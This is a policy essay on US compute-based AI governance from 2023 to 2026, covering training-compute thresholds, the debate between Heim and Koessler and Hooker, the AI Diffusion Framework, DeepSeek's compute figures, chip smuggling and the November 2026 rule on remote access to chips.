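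The network requirement of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second is half the speed of the connections between servers in Nvidia's own A100 systems, so clusters built for large training runs would normally meet it. BIS's 2022 link test applied to the connections inside a server, not those between servers. The order counted only machines in a single data center, so a company could split its chips between two sites and avoid reporting either, although it would still have to report a large enough model trained across both.

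Biden also addressed the "backdoor" Khan had described in 2021, which was that a Chinese company could rent American chips without importing them. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The interim test was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the cluster threshold. Officials would have learned who was renting compute on that scale, but the reporting rules alone would not have stopped anyone from renting it.

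### Why officials counted operations

The FLOP count served as a proxy for a model's danger, which nobody knew how to measure before the model existed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended this choice in detail. The main practical advantage of the FLOP count is that a developer can calculate it in advance. A company planning to train a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text can multiply 6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) and find that training will take slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

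Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can estimate the total without seeing the customer's data or design. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because using fewer operations with the same methods usually produces a worse model. Training costs rise with compute, so the reporting duty would fall on companies that could afford it. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in rented H100 time, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

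The weakness of counting operations is that they are linked to harm only through several steps. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and Heim and Koessler called the resulting proxy "very crude". As an illustration, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Differences in compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

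Officials published no explanation of why they chose 10²⁶. In mid-2024 the largest models had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train, and no developer had officially reported going higher. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the threshold was set where it would cover the next generation of models but not the current one. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, which covered several models already on the market. The Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", but the company can try to show otherwise.

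The case for the biological threshold of 10²³ operations was weaker. At Heim and Koessler's rate, that much compute cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for specialized biological tools, because researchers had not established good scaling laws for them and data quality seemed to matter much more than compute.

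### The case against thresholds, and the reply

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came in July 2024 from Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and performance was changing too fast for any fixed threshold to identify dangerous models.

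Her most striking evidence was that small models repeatedly outperformed large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credited better data and training methods for these gains.

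But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10²³ operations and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, so Llama, the better model, had about 1/22 of the parameters but used about one-fifth of the compute. That is a large gain in efficiency, and it supports Hooker's general point. But both models used far less than 10²⁵ operations, so the comparison cannot show that a small run would match the best models of its time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in reply to such criticism that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

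Improvements made after the main training run are a harder problem. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, give it software tools, or let it compute for longer before it replies. Hooker cited an estimate that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with 10²⁶, but its developer would not have to report it.

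Heim and Koessler accepted the same estimate but concluded that the ranking of models should mostly stay the same, because larger models also benefit from these techniques, and that regulators can set the threshold lower to leave a margin. They recommended counting only the main training run, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. But they wrote before OpenAI released o1, and they thought it unlikely that later improvements would let models skip several generations of scaling.

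*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) took up the question after o1 and concluded that more compute at inference threatened the whole approach, because it might make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it without years of further research on methods. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not be a simple fix, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer cannot know in advance.

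Hooker also asked what a company should count. The order gave no instructions for a developer who continues training someone else's model, or who trains a small model on text written by a large one. A company could also combine several models that each fall below the threshold. Her question about how to count a "mixture of experts" is easier to answer. Such a model sends each token through only some of its parts, but the order referred to the computing power used in training, which includes every operation the chips performed on any part.

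The biological threshold was easier to avoid. It applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the much higher general threshold instead. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had used about six times the biological threshold of 10²³ operations but did not pose a clearly different danger from earlier models.

Over time, a regulator might have good reasons both to raise a fixed compute threshold and to lower it. As compute gets cheaper, more companies can train models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. Meanwhile, better methods let developers achieve the same result with less compute. If methods halve the compute needed each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2025 and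 no longer triggers a report.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. It would also make the rule harder to plan for, because a developer starting a long training run could not be sure how its model would rank against others not yet released.

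Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler defended it only as a first filter, to identify the models regulators should examine more closely. They thought the precautions a developer must take should normally depend on tests of the model itself. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Without a filter, regulators would have to run costly tests on every new model or wait until a model was in use.

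That defense holds up fairly well for the 2023 order, which mostly required reports. Hooker's evidence shows that a FLOP count is a bad measure of danger, which Heim and Koessler also believed. To show that the filter fails, she would have to show that dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gains she described show only that this is possible. Inference compute strengthens her case because it weakens the link between the size of a training run and what the finished model can do. American policy has since moved toward testing abilities directly. A June 2026 order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, directs officials to use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as frontier models.

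### Compute in the National Security Memorandum

Biden had already used a different definition in the National Security Memorandum on AI, which he signed on October 24, 2024. It identified frontier models by how close they came to the best results on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments, according to ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum*. This was practical because the memorandum was largely about how agencies should test and use models, and agencies can measure a finished model's performance, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report models that did not exist yet.

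Compute was still central to the memorandum's account of why AI had become urgent. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes the memorandum's description of a shift in the field toward "increasingly general-purpose and computationally intensive systems". CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* likewise notes that frontier models need orders of magnitude more computing resources than earlier systems did.

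The compute provisions mainly aimed to increase supply at home. Biden told agencies to make chip supply chains more secure and diverse, on the grounds that advanced AI requires "large volumes of advanced chips", as Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI* reports. A national research program was to distribute computing resources to a wider range of developers. The Energy Department had to start a pilot project to test whether federated computing, which combines resources in different places, could handle frontier-scale training and inference, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. In January 2025, Biden issued an order on data centers and their energy supply.

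The memorandum also directed the AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing AI, to examine at least two frontier models before their release. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that this testing was voluntary for companies. If they agreed, the government would learn what large models could do, as the defenders of compute thresholds wanted.

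### The AI Diffusion Framework

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions based on the country, the amount of compute and the buyer's security.

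In its explanation, BIS set out the compute-centric theory more openly than it had in 2022. Officials wrote that progress in AI had come "partly" from dramatic increases in computing power and training data. They noted that leading developers were scaling up their models severalfold each year and planned much larger clusters by the end of the decade. From this they concluded that controls on chips and weights could effectively regulate the spread of advanced AI. Some of the officials were less careful in their later recollections than they had been in writing "partly". A worldwide policy built on compute would still make sense if compute had caused only some of the progress, as long as nobody could train a leading model without a great deal of it.

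BIS sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based in these countries could generally receive chips there without a license or a cap.
- About 120 other countries, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. These had caps on the chips they could import.
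- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes, together with Macau. The earlier restrictions on them remained.

For the middle group, the limit on compute depended on the buyer. The table gives the limits in H100s, each with a TPP (BIS's measure of processing speed) of about 15,800.

| Buyer or route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
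| One buyer in one year, using the exception for small orders | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All other ordinary buyers in a country together, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gave Washington security assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| An approved company from the middle group, in one country by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count toward the country cap, so purchases by most universities and ordinary businesses would not have reduced their country's allocation. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a separate worldwide approval. With it, they could build data centers in middle-group countries without drawing on those countries' caps, as long as they kept at least 75% of their AI compute in the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies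 also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The cap of 50,000 chips therefore covered only part of a country's AI compute, the chips whose owners BIS had not vetted. An approved cloud company with the equivalent of two million H100s could put 140,000 of them in India, for example, in addition to the chips Indian buyers imported under the cap. In exchange for approval, BIS could demand security measures and reports.

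BIS controlled weights for a different reason. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but the resulting weights can fit on a portable drive, since a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. Anyone who steals the weights gets the benefit of the training run without needing the compute, so chip controls cannot protect a lead if the weights are badly guarded. BIS pointed out that weights are especially valuable because much of the rest of a model's design is often public.

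The control applied to closed models, meaning those with private weights, if their training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS exempted weights that a developer had already published, so a company could still train a model above the threshold and release its weights to everyone, including Chinese laboratories. BIS also let the threshold rise as open models improved, because restricting a closed model would achieve little if a stronger one could be downloaded freely. The largest well-known open model of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and put it below the threshold.

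The 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. Under the Framework, passing that threshold could mean that a developer needed a license and strict security before storing a model abroad. Heim and Koessler had argued that compute alone should not determine which protections a model needs, although they accepted some precautions that a developer could later drop. BIS said it would consider a model's performance when reviewing a license application, but whether a developer had to apply still depended on the FLOP count.

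### The cap and the threshold compared

The country cap and the model threshold look unrelated, since one limits the speed of imported chips and the other counts the operations in a training run. The conversion takes two steps. Dividing 790 million by an H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. If a country put all 49,900 chips into one cluster and ran them for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40% of their top speed, they would perform

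49,900 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (7.78 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Under the cap, the ordinary buyers in one country could together import just enough compute for a three-month training run that passes the threshold for controlled weights. Using chips other than H100s would not change this much, because TPP already accounts for speed, so a country could import only half as many chips if each were twice as fast.

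This does not prove that BIS calculated one number from the other, because the result depends on the length of the run. The same cluster would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days and 6 × 10²⁶ in a year. At 8 bits per operation, 790 million TPP equals 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, almost exactly the 10²⁰ that made a cluster reportable under the 2023 order. This match is closer and does not depend on time or utilization. The order did not specify 8 bits, but the match makes it more likely that officials had a cluster of this size in mind.

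A cap fixed until the end of 2027 would have become tighter as training runs grew. If the largest run took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 and training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2027 would take 1.6 × 10²⁷, ten times what the capped cluster could do in 90 days. This is the logic of McGuire's "boiling the frog", applied to countries such as Poland and India.

### The dispute over worldwide caps

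BIS justified worldwide licensing mainly by the risk that chips would end up in China. Even after the 2023 extension, Chinese companies could buy chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide requirement would leave front companies no such country to buy from.

Officials also argued that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, carried some risk of theft even when the buyer was a reliable company in an allied country. But they did not want to stop exports. They wrote that foreign companies needed many chips to find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and that American developers might need to build clusters abroad. Raimondo presented the Framework as a way to keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The exceptions were meant to let other countries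 benefit from AI.

Nvidia objected that BIS was controlling widely available technology and would weaken America's position without improving its security. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Khan had made a similar argument against broad restrictions on sales to China. Allen had replied in 2022 that new customers are of little use to Chinese chip designers who cannot get enough good chips made, and his reply still applied. If the controls on equipment and memory failed, the companies' warning would become much more serious.

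The European Commission complained that BIS had divided the European Union. The list reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) includes 10 of the EU's 27 members, among them Germany, France and Ireland, but leaves out the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria. Goods and services move freely within the EU, so a cap on Poland but not on neighboring Germany was awkward to administer and hard to justify to Poland, a NATO ally. The Commission argued that letting all EU members buy chips without limits was in America's interest.

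Officials could answer that a country's ability to prevent smuggling matters more than its friendship with Washington, and that governments could double their caps by giving assurances. That explains why BIS treated allies differently, but friendly governments now had to negotiate for what they had previously bought freely. The list of countries that had given such assurances was still empty in July 2025.

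The strongest practical objection was that BIS already struggled to enforce narrower rules. Exceptions for small orders and advance approval for large companies would reduce the number of licenses, but officials would still have to track national totals, inspect foreign data centers and detect buyers who split large orders into small ones. An effective system might have stopped more smuggling than the 2023 rules, but with the staff BIS had, it might also have delayed honest customers while determined smugglers kept evading it.

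BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Framework, which left the incoming Trump administration to decide whether to keep it. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the Framework would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The administration announced the Framework's withdrawal that May, before most of its requirements took effect.

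## How the theory fared against events, 2025–2026

On January 20, 2025, the day Biden left office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a general language model it had released the month before. American chip controls on China had by then been in force for more than two years. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, and some concluded that compute mattered less than the Biden officials had thought. DeepSeek published enough about the models to test the claim about compute.

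### What DeepSeek's figures show

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual rule, applied to the parameters in use, gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about ten times the compute used for GPT-3, but less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched the Meta model on general knowledge and clearly beat it at mathematics.

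McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the number of chips DeepSeek claimed was "way too low". The published figures do at least agree with one another. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours for the main part of the training. Dividing the total FLOP for that training by this time gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or about 35% of the H800's top speed at 16 bits, an ordinary rate. Outsiders cannot confirm the token count, so this check would not expose a company that had understated all its figures consistently.

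DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million cost figure covers less than most headlines implied. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.79 million chip-hours of the complete training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments on design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the 2,048-chip cluster. McGuire mentioned private speculation that the true cost was nearer $500 million. Both figures could be right, since the first covers one training run and the second seems to include much of the spending that led up to it. DeepSeek later reported that R1 took only 147,000 more chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent.

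The H800 calculates as fast as an H100, and Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence of what good engineers could do with modern chips that the first rule allowed, but little evidence of what they could do with old chips or under a rule that had blocked the H800. The cluster was also small, and CNAS's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 would be enough for 68 clusters of that size.

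None of this contradicts the claim that capability rises with compute. DeepSeek got more capability from each FLOP, and presumably would have built a stronger model with ten times as many. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. But V3 does count against a belief that often accompanied the theory, that a follower must use about as much compute as the leader did to reach the same level.

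### Compute spent on answers

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. To train it, DeepSeek gave V3's base version problems with answers that a computer could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and training adjusted its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. As training went on, the model wrote longer attempts and checked its earlier steps more. The version that DeepSeek trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students.

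The improvement took little extra training compute, but it increased the compute needed for every answer. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a model of V3's size needs 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and one with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 40 times as much.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, but Epoch AI estimated that it was probably less than that of GPT-4.5, released in February, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI could get more for its money by training a smaller model to reason than by enlarging the model, and had not had time to do as much reasoning training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again, because reasoning training had started from a very small base and would soon cost as much as the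 rest of the training run if companies kept multiplying it.

GPT-5 is a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, in which the best model is the one with the largest training run. Transformer had relied on that pattern when defending compute thresholds against critics such as Hooker, but it stopped holding in 2025. The broader claim that more compute produces better models still holds, since reasoning models also improve with more compute. However, part of that compute now goes into inference, which a count of training FLOP does not include.

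A Chinese company with few chips can train a good reasoning model, as DeepSeek did, but serving that model to hundreds of millions of people, or running it for hours on a problem, takes many chips. Export controls that fail to stop a rival from developing a model may therefore still limit how much the rival can use it.

### Better methods against more chips

If better methods had driven most of the progress, the theory would be wrong about the main cause. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. At that rate, better methods made compute 2.8 times as productive each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year in recent years.

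Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in "effective compute", and taking logarithms gives each one's share of that growth. On the central estimate, compute accounts for 61% and methods for 39%. Compute's share ranges from 49% to 73% across the interval, so compute was probably the larger contributor, but the evidence is compatible with an equal split. It was therefore defensible for officials to call compute the main driver, but not to treat the other inputs as secondary.

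A later study supports the theory in a different way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added other researchers' findings, they could explain a factor of less than 100. Most of the remainder came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, a laboratory needs a lot of compute to benefit fully from some of the best ideas. It would also mean that the halving time is an average over a few large jumps, and a poor guide to the next few years.

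### How far behind Chinese models are

Several groups have measured the distance between American and Chinese models, and their methods differ enough that the results are hard to compare.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index and counts the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese one. In early 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used votes from people who compared two anonymous answers, and found that the leading American model's advantage over the leading Chinese one had shrunk from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Such votes partly reflect which style of answer people like, and they are a weak test of difficult work. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, successor to the U.S. government's AI Safety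 Institute, tested DeepSeek's V3.1 and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. These tasks tested harder skills, but the agency that ran the test belongs to one of the competing countries.

In his 2026 conversation with McGuire, Mallaby put the gap at three to six months. He offered no measurement to support this, but his estimate overlaps with the lower part of Epoch AI's range.

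All of these comparisons use models that companies have released or opened to testers, so they miss any models that laboratories keep to themselves. They can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer tuned it to the tests. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, may have a similar effect. Instead of paying physicists to write and solve problems, for example, a developer can have a stronger model do it.

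A lag in months corresponds to a shortage of compute. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a country with a fifth of the compute is a year behind. If methods also become three times as efficient each year and both countries have them, progress is faster and the same shortage puts that country less than a year behind.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag from compute alone | Lag if methods also improve threefold a year |
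|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 25 times | 24 months | 14 months |

A seven-month lag corresponds to an American compute advantage of between 2.6 and 5 times, far smaller than the difference in chip production. McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will make only 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions about its factories. That 25-fold advantage would imply a lag of 14 to 24 months.

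Several things can account for the difference. Annual production is not the same as the stock of chips in use, and American companies spread their chips over many projects and customers. Chinese companies other than Huawei also make AI chips, and Chinese laboratories have used many chips that Huawei did not make. These laboratories also learn from published research and from American models.

The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that an early lead compounds. America led throughout the period Epoch AI measured, but China's lag fluctuated without steadily growing. McGuire thinks AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could widen the gap, but he concedes that distillation could narrow it, because better American models also give Chinese developers better outputs to train on. Mallaby recalled the head of a major laboratory telling him two or three years earlier that slowing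 China for three or four years would be enough, because the race would then be over. Most of that time has passed, and Chinese companies are still close behind.

### Huawei, smugglers and rented chips

Claims about withholding compute depend on how much China has, and nobody outside China knows the total.

China's domestic production is the best-documented part. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire says that Huawei's best chip is about a fifth as good as Nvidia's best and that, based on Huawei's own plans, Nvidia's will be 17 times better in two years. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Mallaby that a data center has room to combine many weaker chips into a strong system. McGuire agrees in principle, but says that AI chips are large, so more of them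 are defective than phone chips, and that Huawei cannot make enough to combine. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may lack the compute for a frontier training run in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it a lot of chips.

Smuggling is a second source of chips for China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would be about 60,000 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged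 in closed testimony on December 1 that some American AI chips had reached China against the rules, but did not say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

A study described in the Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The researchers took these patterns as signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company may not sell to China. The method is promising because a laboratory cannot easily hide what is in weights it has published. But the patterns could not show where the chips were, and until recently a Chinese company could probably use Blackwells abroad legally.

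That third source, rented compute, may have been the most important. The October 2023 rule covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but did not expressly address renting chip time to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centers there provided compute to Chinese customers. McGuire said in 2026 that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. When Mallaby asked whether that loophole was larger than the part of the policy that the government enforced, McGuire agreed that by then it was.

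One argument for tolerating rentals had been that a cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately, whereas a government that stops selling chips must wait years for the old ones to lose their value. Mallaby granted that it was better for the compute to be in American hands. But the argument works only if the provider knows who its customers are, and Chinese developers can rent through front companies.

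### What Trump kept and changed

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025 but left the rule on the books for another eighteen months. Reuters reports that the resulting gap let data centers for Chinese customers multiply in countries such as Singapore.

The Trump administration changed direction several times on chip sales. It stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that they could resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). McGuire thinks the ban was sensible and the Biden administration's failure to impose it was an oversight. Within weeks of the reversal, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20's security and began discouraging companies from buying it. This fits Chhabra's view that Beijing had already decided against depending on American chips, and it counts against the Treasury's hope of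 gaining leverage from that dependence.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 at calculation and has more and faster memory. The U.S. government would take 25% of the proceeds. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews each license application case by case instead of presuming it will refuse.

Congress published chip licensing data in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports license requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved chips were H200s and a comparable model from AMD. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies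 are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

If all these chips were only as fast as an H200, they would total 13.9 billion TPP. The Diffusion Framework would have allowed ordinary buyers in a country such as Poland 790 million TPP over three years. Within six months, the new administration had approved almost 18 times that amount for China. Running in a single cluster at 40% of top speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 33 days. No single company would have received them all, but deliveries on this scale would have removed the shortage that McGuire's forecast for 2027 and 2028 depends on.

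Most of the chips seem not to have arrived. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur 2026) describes records that mark the large orders as approved but "not shipped". In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

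### The rule of November 2026

The same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental loophole. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the change and attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In 2022 the Treasury had been the department most opposed to tight controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the unusual wording suggests that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

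Since November 19, a supplier has needed a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together toward the limit, which also applies when an existing data center takes on such customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

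Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 758 H100s. Running at 40% of top speed, they would need about 127 days to perform as many operations as DeepSeek used for V3, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS has therefore left Chinese companies enough rented compute to reproduce a good 2024 model but far too little to train a leading one. A company could rent the same amount from each of several unconnected data centers, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

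The loophole may not be fully closed. Reuters describes the new limit as applying to data centers outside the United States. If so, a Chinese company could still rent chips located in the United States, the "backdoor" that Khan described in 2021.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which surprised lawyers who advise the industry. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. An operator challenging the rule in court could cite the bureau's own earlier position. Nvidia now supports legislation to give BIS authority over remote access, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

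BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts remain: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The country caps are gone, but there is again a global rule about who may use large amounts of compute, under the same president who had set the earlier one aside.

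Congress may go further. Huang resigned in November after a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under investigation for diverting chips. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The scandal added momentum to bills that lawmakers had been working on for months. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December 4, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defense bill. The three bills, none of which was yet law, deal with sales of AI chips to China, sales of chipmaking equipment, and verifying where exported chips are.

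### The dispute over results

Hypothetical figures illustrate McGuire's "boiling the frog" argument. Suppose a Chinese company could stay six months behind the frontier for $500 million in 2025. If compute grew fivefold a year at constant prices, the company would need $12.5 billion in 2027 and 25 times as many chips of the same kind, and a state could find the money more easily than the chips.

McGuire's argument implies that the gap should widen, but by early 2026 it had not clearly done so. He can answer that H800s, smuggling and foreign clouds have delayed the effect. He may be right, but that answer makes his prediction hard to refute while any loophole remains. If the rental rule holds and large chip sales do not resume, the next two years will test his argument much more fairly.

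Chhabra prefers to compare Chinese AI with what it might have been without the controls. He said on ChinaTalk that the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as its talent and energy supply. Jordan Schneider thought that without the controls SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel. Both views are guesses, but the Chinese industry's behavior supports Chhabra's premise that it is short of compute. Suppliers asked for permission to ship 3.4 million chips in six months. When BIS announced the rental rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". His complaint is more credible than most statements by interested companies, because opponents of controls usually argue that they don't work.

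Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. He argues that a lead of three to six months matters little if the country that is behind puts its models to use sooner, since companies and armies take years to adapt to a new technology. McGuire concedes this for a small gap, but says that no advantage in application could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He adds that if China matched America's models and used them faster, it would be ahead. His reply justifies wanting a larger lead but does not show that the controls have produced one.

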